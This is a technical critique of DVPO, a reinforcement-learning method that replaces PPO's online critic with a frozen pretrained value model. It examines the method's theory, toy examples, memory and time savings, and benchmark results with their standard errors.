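3. Let the policy answer new prompts, and run the GVM once over each answer to get a value at every token.
4. Use those values as the token weights in a clipped PPO update, then return to step 3.

### Training on stored answers

The stored answers come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and every answer has a numerical score. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues used 30% of the data to fine-tune the policy, 50% to train the GVM and 20% for policy training. They trained PPO's reward model on the same 50%. For a separate experiment on the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores came from UltraRM, an existing reward model. DVPO therefore removes the reward model from policy training, but a reward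 model may still help prepare the data.

The GVM starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, which is also the policy's starting point. Training uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additional ones. The loss is the temporal-difference loss, here for action values:

$$\big(r_t + \gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

The GVM's prediction at the last token converges to the answer's score. Earlier predictions are then learned from later ones, back to the first token, so the prediction at each prefix converges to the average score of the stored answers that begin with it. Because the loss always takes the next token from the stored answer, this average reflects the models that wrote the dataset, not the policy that DVPO will train.

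Several stored answers to one prompt may share their first few words, but longer prefixes usually occur only once. Suppose an answer has a score of 8 and differs from all the others from its fifth token onwards. The loss is then smallest if the GVM outputs 8 at each of those tokens, so a GVM that fitted the stored data perfectly would be no more informative about them individually than a reward model's score.

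No label in the data marks the token where an answer went wrong, so the differences in value between tokens must come from generalisation. The same weights predict values for many thousands of prefixes, so a prefix that contains a factual error can get a low value because it resembles prefixes of other low-scoring answers. Whether the GVM locates the error correctly depends on what it learned from those other answers.

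### Labels of +1 and −1

Many preference datasets record only which of two answers people preferred, without scores. For these, Huang and colleagues assign +1 to the preferred answer and −1 to the rejected one, and train the GVM on those numbers in the same way. They report comparable performance.

These labels change what the value means. If a share $p$ of the stored answers with a given prefix won their comparison, the average label is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The GVM then predicts how often an answer with that prefix beats its rival, which depends on the rival. In the table below, each answer from the two-token example is compared with rivals sampled from either the weak policy or the stronger one. The answer with the higher score always wins, and two identical answers count as 0.

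| Answer | Score | Average label against the weak policy | Average label against the stronger policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-good | 1 | +0.85 | +0.55 |
| A-bad | 0 | −0.65 | −0.95 |
| B-good | 0.6 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| B-bad | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.65 |

B-good goes from a positive label to a negative one although the answer hasn't changed. The four answers keep their order only because they all face the same rivals. If the dataset paired B-good only with A-good, and B-bad only with A-bad, B-good would get −1 and the worse answer B-bad would get +1. The GVM's loss treats every defeat the same. A Bradley-Terry reward model is less prone to this problem because its loss compares the two scores directly, so losing to a very good answer lowers an answer's score only slightly.

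One advantage of the labels over raw scores is that they average zero for every prompt, because each pair contributes one +1 and one −1. With raw scores, an easy prompt has higher values than a hard one at every token, and DVPO passes this difference on to the policy update.

### An advantage with nothing subtracted

The update in step 4 is PPO's clipped objective with a different weight:

$$\hat A_t = \hat Q(s_t, a_t)$$

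In their theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the action value, but the algorithm as they define it subtracts nothing.

If the values are correct, the omission doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual updates noisier. The table below shows this for the weak policy's first choice in the two-token example, with the log-odds of A as the only parameter. A policy-gradient update to the log-probability of A adds half the weight to this parameter, and an update to the log-probability of B subtracts half the weight.

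| Weight | Push if the policy wrote A | Push if the policy wrote B | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action value (0.3 or 0.5) | +0.15 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Advantage (−0.1 or +0.1) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final score minus 0.4 | +0.3 or −0.2 | −0.1 or 0 | −0.05 | 0.0275 |

With the true advantage, every rollout moves the parameter in the right direction by the same amount. Using the action value instead makes a rollout that begins with A move it in the wrong direction. The variance is then even higher than in the last row, which needs no value model beyond the constant 0.4. So a perfect value model can give a noisier update at this token than the plain score with a good baseline.

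The first version of the paper, from February 2025, normalised the values within each batch by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the batch contained only the example prompt, the average would be 0.4 and the wrong-way push would disappear. But a real batch mixes prompts. Suppose the values are near 0.9 on an easy question and near 0.1 on a hard one, with an average of 0.5. After the subtraction, nearly every token on the easy question gets about +0.4 and nearly every token on the hard one gets about −0.4, whatever its own effect. These pushes cancel over many rollouts but add noise to each one.

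The GVM's previous output would be a better baseline and would require almost no extra computation. Subtracting it from the current output gives the change in value at each token after the first. For the first token, the GVM would need to produce a sensible output at the end of the prompt.

Huang and colleagues also train on each batch four times. From the second gradient step onwards, clipping can prevent the effect of omitting the baseline from averaging out to zero.

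### Where the KL penalty enters

DVPO evidently uses a KL penalty, but the objective Huang and colleagues give has no KL term, so it doesn't show where the penalty is applied. They trained DVPO with the same settings as PPO, including an initial KL coefficient of 0.2 and a target divergence of 0.1, which implies that the coefficient adapts during training. They also count a reference model among the networks DVPO keeps in memory, and it would serve no purpose there without a KL penalty.

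The effect of the penalty for departing from the reference model depends on where DVPO applies it. In PPO, a token's return includes the penalties of all later tokens, and the critic learns to predict them. The GVM learned only from the scores of stored answers, so its values don't account for future penalties. If DVPO subtracts the penalty from each token's weight, the weight reflects that token's own departure from the reference model but not the later departures it leads to. Adding the penalty to the loss as a separate term, as GRPO does, would not change the weights.

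### Whose value does the model predict?

The answers in UltraFeedback come from many policies. Suppose half the stored answers in the two-token example come from the weak policy and half from the stronger one. "Good" follows A 30% of the time in the weak policy's answers and 90% of the time in the stronger policy's. The average score after A is therefore 0.6, which matches neither the weak policy's value of 0.3 nor the stronger policy's value of 0.9.

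Huang and colleagues propose a way around this. The GVM takes an extra input $\tau$, a sample of questions with a given policy's answers, and predicts $\hat Q(\tau, s, a)$. The questions in $\tau$ can be unrelated to the current prompt because they only need to show the policy's style, accuracy and areas of knowledge. An ideal GVM would output 0.3 after A when given samples from the weak policy, and 0.9 when given samples from the stronger one. If the trainer kept replacing $\tau$ with fresh samples from the policy, the predictions could follow the policy as it improved, even with the GVM's weights frozen.

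The description of the experiments suggests a simpler model. Each training instance consists of a prompt, a response and a reward, with no sample of other answers. The theoretical analysis includes $\tau$ in the state to simplify the notation and calls the model policy-agnostic. The introduction also justifies omitting $\tau$ on the grounds that the return depends on a solution's correctness or the preference for it, regardless of which policy produced it. This is true of a finished answer but not of a prefix.

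Without $\tau$, the GVM gives the weak policy a weight of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. This pushes the policy towards A from the first step, although A is still the worse choice for this policy. At the second token, the GVM gives "good" a 1 and "bad" a 0, and once the policy writes "good" after A more than half the time, A becomes the better choice. The error is harmless here because the dataset contains continuations that the policy could learn to write. If the policy couldn't learn them, the GVM would keep steering it towards openings that it finishes badly.

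The value model in *$V_0$*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, also aims to serve any policy without retraining, but only at "state zero", when the policy has the prompt and hasn't written anything yet. Its estimate can serve as a baseline, so errors do less harm than in the GVM, where the estimates are the weights themselves.

### The Beijing example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the GVM's output with the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?", which wrongly assumes that Beijing is an island. One answer corrects the assumption with the words "not an island", while the other accepts it and says "is an island". The GVM gives a value of 0.2099 at "not" in the correct answer, and values of −0.6177 at "is" and −0.4766 at "an" in the incorrect one.

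DVPO uses these values as weights, so the update would make "not" more likely and "is" and "an" less likely. A teacher would want the changes to "not" and "is". The example also shows that the GVM's output can vary within an answer and turn negative in the passage with the error, which a reward model's single score could not do.

Huang and colleagues interpret the numbers as the importance or correctness of each token, but a value is a forecast for the whole answer up to that point. The value rises by 0.14 from "is" to "an", so by the definition of an advantage, "an" slightly improved the answer's prospects. Its value is negative because of the word before it. The correct answer also contains "an", and the word is not a mistake in either place. Likewise, the value of 0.2099 at "not" shows that the forecast was favourable after that word, but we would have to compare it with the value just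 before to see how much the word contributed.

A single example also can't show how often the GVM gets such cases right. On held-out pairs, the GVM built from Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the better answer the higher average value 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result only measures how well the GVM compares whole answers. Testing the individual values would require a policy to complete the same prefix many times, so that the average score of the completions could be compared with the GVM's prediction.

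### Memory and time

Of the four networks in PPO, two are in training. DVPO holds three (the policy, the reference model and the GVM) and trains only the policy. Dropping the critic's training saves the most, because a network in training needs memory for its gradients and the optimiser's records as well as its weights. Huang and colleagues measured both methods on eight A100 GPUs:

| Method and policy size | Memory per GPU | Time per step | Steps to convergence |
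| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, 3 billion parameters | 41.43 GB | 23 s | 600 |
| DVPO, 3 billion | 27.50 GB | 13 s | 450 |
| PPO, 8 billion | 78.96 GB | 70 s | 1,250 |
| DVPO, 8 billion | 60.49 GB | 48 s | 810 |

DVPO used 34% less memory and 43% less time per step than PPO at the smaller model size, and 23% less memory and 31% less time at the larger. The savings at the two sizes aren't directly comparable, because PPO ran out of memory on the larger model under the first set-up and Huang and colleagues switched to another. The second set-up splits the networks further across the GPUs, so removing a network frees less memory on each GPU.

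Multiplying time per step by the number of steps gives 3.8 hours for PPO and 1.6 for DVPO at 3 billion parameters, and 24.3 and 10.8 hours at 8 billion. These totals are less certain than the time per step, because they depend on where each learning curve appeared to peak. They also leave out the one-time training beforehand of PPO's reward model and DVPO's GVM.

DVPO's savings are relative to PPO. GRPO and ReMax also train only the policy, and they hold three networks, as DVPO does: the policy, a reward model, and a reference model. DVPO may still save on sampling compared with them, because it doesn't need GRPO's group of answers to each prompt or ReMax's extra greedy answer.

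## Does training a value model give the same information as training a reward model?

Huang and colleagues argue that training both a reward model and a critic, as the standard RLHF pipeline does, is redundant. People stop supplying labels before policy training begins, after which the reward model stays fixed and the critic learns only from its scores. So whatever the critic learns must already have been in the preference data, and a value model trained directly on those data could have learned it without a reward model.

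This argument leaves out the policy. The value of a prefix $s$ is a sum over all the finished answers $y$ that begin with it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid s)\, r(x,y)$$

The preference data give information about $r$, how much people like each answer. They don't determine $\pi(y \mid s)$, the probability that the policy writes that answer, which changes throughout training. The value doesn't depend on the policy only when the answer is finished, because the sum then has one term with probability 1.

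### The lemma and its proof

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean and Mean*, the first version of the DVPO paper, turned the argument into a theorem, and the current version presents it as a lemma. It has three assumptions:

- The reward model $R$ differs from the true reward by at most $\epsilon_R$ on the stored data.
- The value model $Q_\psi$ differs from the policy's true action values $Q^\pi$ by at most $\epsilon_Q$ on the same data.
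- Neither model receives any further true rewards.

Policy-gradient updates based on $R$ and on $Q_\psi$ therefore differ by an amount that depends only on the two errors and is zero when both errors are zero.

The proof begins by using the Bellman equation to turn the reward model into a value model for the current policy:

$$\hat Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\hat Q_R(s',a')\big]$$

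For text, $\hat Q_R$ is the reward model's average score over the answers the policy generates from prefix $s$ followed by token $a$. If the reward model is accurate and the stored data cover enough cases, $\hat Q_R$ is within $\epsilon_{R2Q}$ of $Q^\pi$.

Either estimate can now supply the weights in a policy gradient. With the reward model, the gradient is

$$g_R = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(\hat Q_R(s_t,a_t) - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

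and $g_Q$ is the same expression with $Q_\psi$ in place of $\hat Q_R$. The baseline $b$ cancels in $g_R - g_Q$, which leaves only the differences between the two sets of action values. The triangle inequality limits those:

$$\big|\hat Q_R - Q_\psi\big| \;\le\; \big|\hat Q_R - Q^\pi\big| + \big|Q^\pi - Q_\psi\big| \;\le\; \epsilon_{R2Q} + \epsilon_Q$$

If answers have at most $T$ tokens and the gradient of a token's log-probability never has a length above $G$, then

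$$\|g_R - g_Q\| \le T\,G\,(\epsilon_{R2Q} + \epsilon_Q).$$

Huang and colleagues leave the right-hand side as an unspecified function that shrinks to zero with the errors.

The proof is sound, but it establishes very little. Any two estimates that are close to the same number are close to each other. The lemma would hold even if $Q_\psi$ came from an entirely different dataset, so it can't show that a critic is redundant. The only substantive claim is the assumption that a frozen value model is close to the current policy's action values.

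Small errors also don't guarantee similar training. In the two-token example, the weak policy's action values are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Overestimating A and underestimating B by just over 0.1 each reverses that order, and the update then favours A instead of B.

### From "equivalent" to "informationally equivalent"

In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues called pretrained reward models and value models "functionally interchangeable". This is hard to defend as stated, because a reward model scores finished answers while a value model predicts the scores that unfinished answers will eventually receive. In the 2026 ICLR version, they compare two procedures instead, and say that training a reward model and then deriving a value model from it is "informationally equivalent" to training the value model directly.

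The new wording is easier to defend, because it can be read as a claim about what the labels contribute. Processing data can't add information about where the data came from, a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality. A reward model processes the labels, and a critic processes the reward model's scores, so the critic can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels did.

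But the critic is also trained on the policy's new answers. Once the policy writes "good" 90% of the time after A, about 90% of rollouts that begin with A score 1, and the critic's prediction after A rises from 0.3 towards 0.9. The critic has learned about the policy's new behavior without any new judgments, and it could not have learned this from the stored labels.

The assumption that no new labels arrive holds for a single run of RLHF with a fixed reward model, but not for training with a verifier, where every rollout gets a new and correct score, or for a project that collects fresh preferences between rounds.

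### One frozen number for two policies

A value model whose input doesn't identify the policy cannot keep satisfying the lemma's assumption as the policy changes. If its output is within $\epsilon_Q$ of the true value for two different policies, those true values are at most $2\epsilon_Q$ apart. After A they are 0.3 for the weak policy and 0.9 for the stronger one, so $\epsilon_Q$ is at least 0.3 however much data the model is trained on. The model also can't rank A and B correctly for both policies. The value after B is 0.5 for both, so the same output after A would have to be below 0.5 for the weak policy and above 0.5 for the stronger one.

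The lemma's notation avoids this problem by including $\tau$, the sample of the policy's other answers, in the state. The lemma therefore applies to a model that receives information about the policy as input, while the experiments appear to use a model without that input.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a study of value models that reason in text before giving an estimate, offers some evidence that knowledge of the policy matters. It reports that GPT-5 estimated values poorly from a prompt alone, although language models judge finished answers well. The paper suggests that this is because a value is specific to one policy. Information about the policy in the model's context consistently improved the estimates but could not replace training. Policy dependence may not be the whole explanation, since an unfinished answer could be harder to assess for other reasons.

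The DVPO paper concludes in its appendix that because both models stay fixed, the gradients they induce "remain constant over time". This is wrong for the reward model, because the Bellman equation for $\hat Q_R$ contains the current policy. As the policy improves, $\hat Q_R$ after A rises from 0.3 to 0.9, while $R$ doesn't change.

Running the equation in the other direction exposes the same problem. Huang and colleagues recover a reward from the value model by subtracting the expected next action value:

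$$\hat R(s,a) = Q_\psi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_\psi(s',a')\big]$$

With the weak policy's values and continuations, this gives $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$ for the token A, which is correct because only the last token earns a reward. With the same values and the stronger policy's continuations, it gives $0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$. The recovered reward now penalizes writing A only because the earlier, weak policy was bad at finishing such answers, not because any person expressed a preference against A.

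### Where the frozen values lead

The two-token example shows what this does over a whole training run. Both methods below start with the exact scores of all four answers and the weak policy's exact values. One freezes those values and uses them as token weights, as DVPO does. The other uses a critic that always gives the current policy's exact values. Each of the policy's three choices (A or B, and "good" or "bad" after each) has its own log-odds parameter, and training follows the average gradient in small steps.

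| | Start | When A becomes the better opening | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A, frozen values | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Probability of A, up-to-date critic | 50% | 44% | 100% |
| Expected score, frozen values | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Expected score, up-to-date critic | 0.4 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

At first the two runs are almost the same. A is the worse opening for the weak policy, so both methods correctly make it less likely. But the rollouts that begin with A also train the policy to write "good" after it. Once the policy does so about 51% of the time, A becomes the better opening. The up-to-date critic's values change accordingly, and training with it starts to make A more likely. The frozen values are still 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so training with them keeps making A less likely until the policy always writes B-good.

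Both methods had the same labels, so the difference between 0.6 and 1.0 can't come from the preference data. It doesn't strictly depend on having a critic either, because GRPO and ReMax use the scores of new answers directly and their average update to A would also reverse.

The policy can reach 1.0 only if it keeps sampling A. If A started at 1% and each batch had 20 rollouts, 82% of the batches would contain no A, and noise in training could make the policy stop sampling A before it learned to finish it well. The policy would then stay at 0.6 even with a perfect critic.

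How often real text behaves like this is an empirical question. A false statement near the start of an answer probably lowers the score whichever policy writes the rest, so its frozen value would stay roughly right. An ambitious method of proof is more like token A, because it helps only a policy that can complete the proof. Frozen values are likely to do more harm in tasks like the proof, where training is supposed to teach the policy to finish what it previously couldn't.

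### Reward models go stale too

The comparison so far has assumed that the reward model's scores are always correct. In practice, its errors also grow as the policy drifts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. A reward model of limited capacity can't match human judgement everywhere, so training fits it best to the kind of answers in the dataset, which normally come from the starting policy. Once the policy has changed, different parameters would fit its answers better.

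Their remedy uses the old labels again. It retrains the reward model with a weight on each pair,

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more. In a summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters, a larger reward model played the part of the human judge. Policies trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and with two retrainings of the reward model the figure rose to 73.6% (both averages over three runs).

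Only part of the gain comes from the better reward model. At each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, so a thousandfold change in probability alters a pair's weight by less than 1%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reward models need some correction during training than that this particular reweighting provides it.

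The result has mixed implications for DVPO. A frozen reward model can also mislead a policy, so the problem isn't unique to DVPO's frozen value model. But if a reward model can learn more from the same labels after the policy changes, then having no new labels doesn't mean there is nothing left to learn.

An online critic is also imperfect. Ackermann and colleagues restarted the critic with each new reward model and got worse results when they restarted it more often, probably because a new critic is inaccurate at first. Li and colleagues measured this inaccuracy with explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their critic began at −32 and took 800 training steps to reach about 0.55. A frozen value model that is slightly out of date may well beat a critic that never catches up. On stored pairs, DVPO's value model ranked answers better than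 PPO's critic.

### Can a frozen model last through training?

Li and colleagues also tested a frozen critic on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. They used the critic's output at the last token as the only reward, after correcting it for length and rounding it to 0 or 1. Over 310 steps, the critic's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers did not decline significantly.

This is encouraging for frozen models, but the test was mild. The critic came from the same training run as the policy, which had already been through 700 steps, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 40.0% to 41.1%. The test also used values at the end of each answer, where they depend least on the policy. The critic was much less informative earlier in an answer. When it compared attempts at the same problem, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 60% of the time after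 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096, against 50% for guessing. The lemma needs numerically accurate values at every token, not just a good ranking.

The frozen critic failed on unfamiliar text. When answers were cut off at 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% were complete, and only 21% of the answers the critic marked as correct were correct. As a policy trained under that limit, the share of training problems it solved rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy on validation problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

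The KL penalty, which holds the policy near familiar answers, also limits how fast values go out of date. For scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\big|V^\pi(s) - V^\mu(s)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s)\big)},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy whose values the model learned and the divergence covers the whole rest of the answer. After A, the stronger policy has a divergence of 0.79 from the weak one, so the value can have moved by at most 0.63, and it has in fact moved by 0.6. Divergence adds up over tokens, however. At an average of 0.004 per token, 500 tokens bring the bound to 1, which allows the value to be anything at all.

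The protection also limits what the policy can learn. The weak policy's values rank A and B correctly only while the policy writes "good" after A no more than about half the time. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy within that limit would also prevent it from learning to write the best answer, A-good, reliably.

Huang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in a separate set of DVPO runs. For coefficients between 0.01 and 0.10, scores stayed between 37.5 and 39.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard and between 41.0 and 42.6 on AlpacaEval. Making the penalty ten times weaker did no obvious damage, which suggests that outdated values weren't a serious problem in those runs. A measure of how far each policy had moved would make this evidence stronger.

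Training a value model on answers from a wider range of policies can also help it stay accurate as the policy changes. *S3AC* (2026) compares a critic pretrained on answers from policies of several strengths with one pretrained only on the initial policy's answers. The initial policy got 5.0% of its answers above 24,000 tokens right, while a much later version got 61.8% right, so a critic that had seen only the early answers would expect long answers to fail. The critic with broader data predicted better at first and led to faster learning and a better final policy, though the two critics also differed in the amount of data. Both kept learning during policy training, and the gap between them narrowed, which shows that online training can partly make up for less varied data.

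### What Huang and colleagues concede

Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. DVPO assumes that the stored preferences cover the relevant answers and that the value model's errors are bounded. Its guidance doesn't adapt as the policy changes and "may fail in highly non-stationary settings". A frozen value model also can't make full use of new human or environment feedback that arrives during training. They suggest refreshing the value model periodically with new preference data, but not so often that training becomes unstable.

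Refreshing the value model would help, and it doesn't require new preference labels. The model's last-token output can score new rollouts, and retraining on those scores would update the earlier values for the current policy. In the example, this would move the value after A from 0.3 to 0.9. The refreshed model would be close to PPO's critic, but updated less often, and retraining it would use some of the memory and time that DVPO saves.

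### When the equivalence holds

A value model and a reward model are exactly equivalent at the last token of an answer, because the action value there is the score. They are therefore the same for one-token answers, such as a yes or a no. The average update is also the same at the very start of training if the value model has learned the starting policy's values perfectly. DVPO doesn't meet this condition, because the answers in UltraFeedback come from a mixture of other models.

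After the first update, the value model must be accurate for the prefixes the policy now generates and the way it now continues them. Fresh samples in $\tau$ or regular retraining on new rollouts could achieve this, though neither may be necessary if the policy hardly changes. The remaining errors must be smaller than the differences in value between competing tokens. There must also be no verifier or person supplying new scores, because a frozen model would not reflect them.

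DVPO can still reach the best policy without equivalence, as long as the frozen value model gives the right token the highest value at every prefix, even if the values themselves are wrong. In the example, the value model trained on equal numbers of answers from the weak and stronger policies meets this condition because it gives A a higher value than B.

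## What did the direct comparison find?

Huang and colleagues tested whether frozen values rank real tokens well enough to train a good policy. In their experiments, DVPO clearly improved a policy that could already follow instructions, and it scored slightly higher than PPO. But the differences from PPO are so small that they could be due to chance, and the two methods differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the results whether token-level values helped.

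### Models, baselines and benchmarks

Huang and colleagues used two settings. In the base setting, they started from Llama3-8B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Base, which had no instruction training, and carried out all three stages of RLHF themselves. They used the split of UltraFeedback described earlier, started PPO and DVPO from the same fine-tuned policy, and trained both on the same 10,000 or so prompts. They also trained the two methods' feedback models on the same stored answers. In the instruction setting, they started policy training from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

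The baselines in the current version of the paper are PPO, GRPO, ReMax and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, normally without a reward model or new rollouts. Huang and colleagues state that a reward model supplied the signal for all four. For DPO, the reward model presumably chose the preferred answer in each pair.

The comparison tested the policies on three public benchmarks, each judged by a language model. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, and the judge scores answers from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and reports how often the judge picks the policy's answer over a reference answer. AlpacaEval reports a similar win rate on 805 instructions and corrects it for length, because language-model judges tend to favour long answers. The scores in UltraFeedback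 also come from a language model, GPT-4, so a gain on these benchmarks shows that a policy moved towards what language models rate highly, which may differ from what people prefer. This limitation applies to both DVPO and its baselines.

### Policy scores

The first version of the paper, from 2025, gives these scores:

| Starting model | Training | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
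| Llama3-8B-Base | Fine-tuning only | 10.3 | 9.79 | 4.87 |
| | PPO | 11.7 | 11.14 | 4.98 |
| | DVPO | 11.8 | 11.33 | 5.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | Fine-tuning only | 10.4 | 8.19 | 5.22 |
| | PPO | 13.5 | 11.54 | 5.33 |
| | DVPO | 15.1 | 12.33 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 12.6 | 17.11 | 6.60 |
| | DPO | 16.3 | 26.80 | 6.30 |
| | ReMax | 21.9 | 20.55 | 6.67 |
| | DVPO | 24.7 | 27.43 | 6.79 |

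DVPO and PPO nearly tie on Llama3-8B-Base. The gap is wider on the 3-billion-parameter model and widest on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which the current version of the paper adds. On that model, DVPO scored 39.2% on Arena-Hard and PPO scored 36.3%.

The 8-billion-parameter runs look weak. After reinforcement learning with either method, the smaller base model beat the larger one on all three benchmarks. This may be because the smaller model is a newer release, but the training settings may also not have suited the larger one. If so, both methods were working badly when they nearly tied.

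### How much of this could be luck?

A benchmark with a few hundred prompts gives only a rough estimate of a policy's win rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For DVPO's 39.2% on Arena-Hard, this is 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two policies is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Applied to the reported scores, the formula gives:

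| Comparison | Arena-Hard: difference | Standard error | AlpacaEval: difference | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVPO and PPO, Llama3-8B-Base | +0.1 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 1.6 |
| DVPO and PPO, Llama3.2-3B-Base | +1.6 | 2.2 | +0.8 | 1.6 |
| DVPO and fine-tuning only, Llama3-8B-Base | +1.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| DVPO and fine-tuning only, Llama3.2-3B-Base | +4.7 | 2.1 | +4.1 | 1.5 |
| DVPO and ReMax, Mistral-7B-Instruct | +2.8 | 2.7 | +6.9 | 2.1 |
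| DVPO and DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | +8.4 | 2.5 | +0.6 | 2.2 |
| DVPO and no further training, Mistral-7B-Instruct | +12.1 | 2.4 | +10.3 | 2.1 |

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The standard errors here are probably somewhat too large, because both policies answer the same prompts and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. If the two policies' results on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors would shrink by 29%. The standard error formula is also approximate for AlpacaEval, because AlpacaEval corrects for length.

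The bottom row is the best evidence in the paper. DVPO's gain over the original Mistral-7B-Instruct is about five standard errors on both benchmarks, so training with a frozen value model can evidently produce a policy that these judges prefer to the original. The differences between DVPO and PPO are all much smaller relative to their standard errors. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, DVPO leads PPO by 2.9 points on Arena-Hard, with a standard error of 3.1, or about 2.2 assuming the correlation above.

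If we assume that MT-Bench scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the standard error of the difference between two average scores is about 0.3. DVPO leads PPO by 0.03 points on the larger base model and 0.40 on the smaller one.

The near-tie on Llama3-8B-Base is also weak evidence that DVPO matches PPO. The 95% interval for the Arena-Hard difference runs from about −3.9 to +4.1 points, while PPO's gain over the fine-tuned model is only 1.4 points. The result on 500 prompts is therefore consistent with DVPO losing all of that gain or more than doubling it. It is unclear whether either method improved on the fine-tuned model at all. If both barely changed the policy, they would get similar scores even if one method were much better.

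DVPO beat PPO on Arena-Hard with all three starting models reported here, which is some evidence in its favor. If the methods were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. The other two benchmarks don't add independent trials, because they test the same trained policies.

These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. Training adds randomness through the order of the prompts and the answers the policy samples, so two PPO runs with different random seeds would also end with different scores. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

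### ReMax and DPO

In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues attribute DVPO's lead over ReMax to finer-grained feedback, since ReMax gives every token of an answer the same weight. DVPO's 6.9-point lead on AlpacaEval is too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

However, the ReMax policy in that comparison appears to be a model that ReMax's developers had already released. It may therefore differ from the other policy in its prompts, number of training steps and KL coefficient, as well as in the density of its feedback. Both methods used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which Huang and colleagues chose to match the ReMax set-up. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 7-billion-parameter value model was still trained to imitate a larger reward model, so the result can't show that value pretraining makes reward models unnecessary.

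The comparison with DPO depends heavily on the benchmark. DVPO beats DPO by 8.4 points on Arena-Hard and by 0.6 on AlpacaEval. ReMax beats DPO by 5.6 points on Arena-Hard but trails it by 6.3 on AlpacaEval. Longer answers from DVPO and ReMax could explain this pattern, because AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length. The benchmarks' different prompts could also explain it. Average answer lengths for each policy would help decide between these explanations.

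### The value model and the reward model as judges

The two feedback models can also be compared directly, without training a policy. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and a model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher. This test needs one score per answer, so Huang and colleagues converted the GVM's many values into a single score with a calculation based on the Bellman equation.

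With Llama3 8B as the base, the GVM was less accurate than the reward model on Chat, which consists of fairly easy conversational pairs (88.3% versus 95.5%). It was more accurate on Chat-Hard, where the worse answer often looks good (67.5% versus 58.5%). The reward model did better on Safety, and the GVM did better on Reasoning. Chat and Chat-Hard each have roughly 400 pairs, so the standard errors of the differences on these two sets are about 2 and 3 points. The feedback models thus differ more clearly than the policies that PPO and DVPO trained with them.

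These results cast some doubt on the claim that both models hold the same information, at least for models trained in practice. The training labels may explain part of the difference. A GVM trained on UltraFeedback's scores learns that one answer got 9 and another 3, while a reward model trained on pairs learns only that the first was better, not by how much.

To test whether the form of the labels matters, Huang and colleagues also trained GVMs on scores from different sources, including the +1 and −1 labels. The GVMs had similar accuracy, but Huang and colleagues didn't train policies with each version. Small differences in accuracy across whole answers could hide larger differences in the token values that DVPO uses.

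The training settings also differed, so one of the two models may simply have had better settings. In the first version, the reward model's learning rate was ten times the GVM's ($2 \times 10^{-5}$ against $2 \times 10^{-6}$), and its batch size was 4 instead of 32.

### Which values identify the better answer?

The first version also reports how well different summaries of the token values from the Mistral-7B-Instruct GVM identify the better answer in a held-out pair. The average value gave the 64.5% accuracy described earlier. The other rows use a percentile of the values within each answer, so the 1st percentile is close to the answer's lowest token value.

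| Summary of the token values | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Average | 64.5 |
| 1st percentile | 56.0 |
| 5th percentile | 58.5 |
| 10th percentile | 59.8 |
| 90th percentile | 61.5 |
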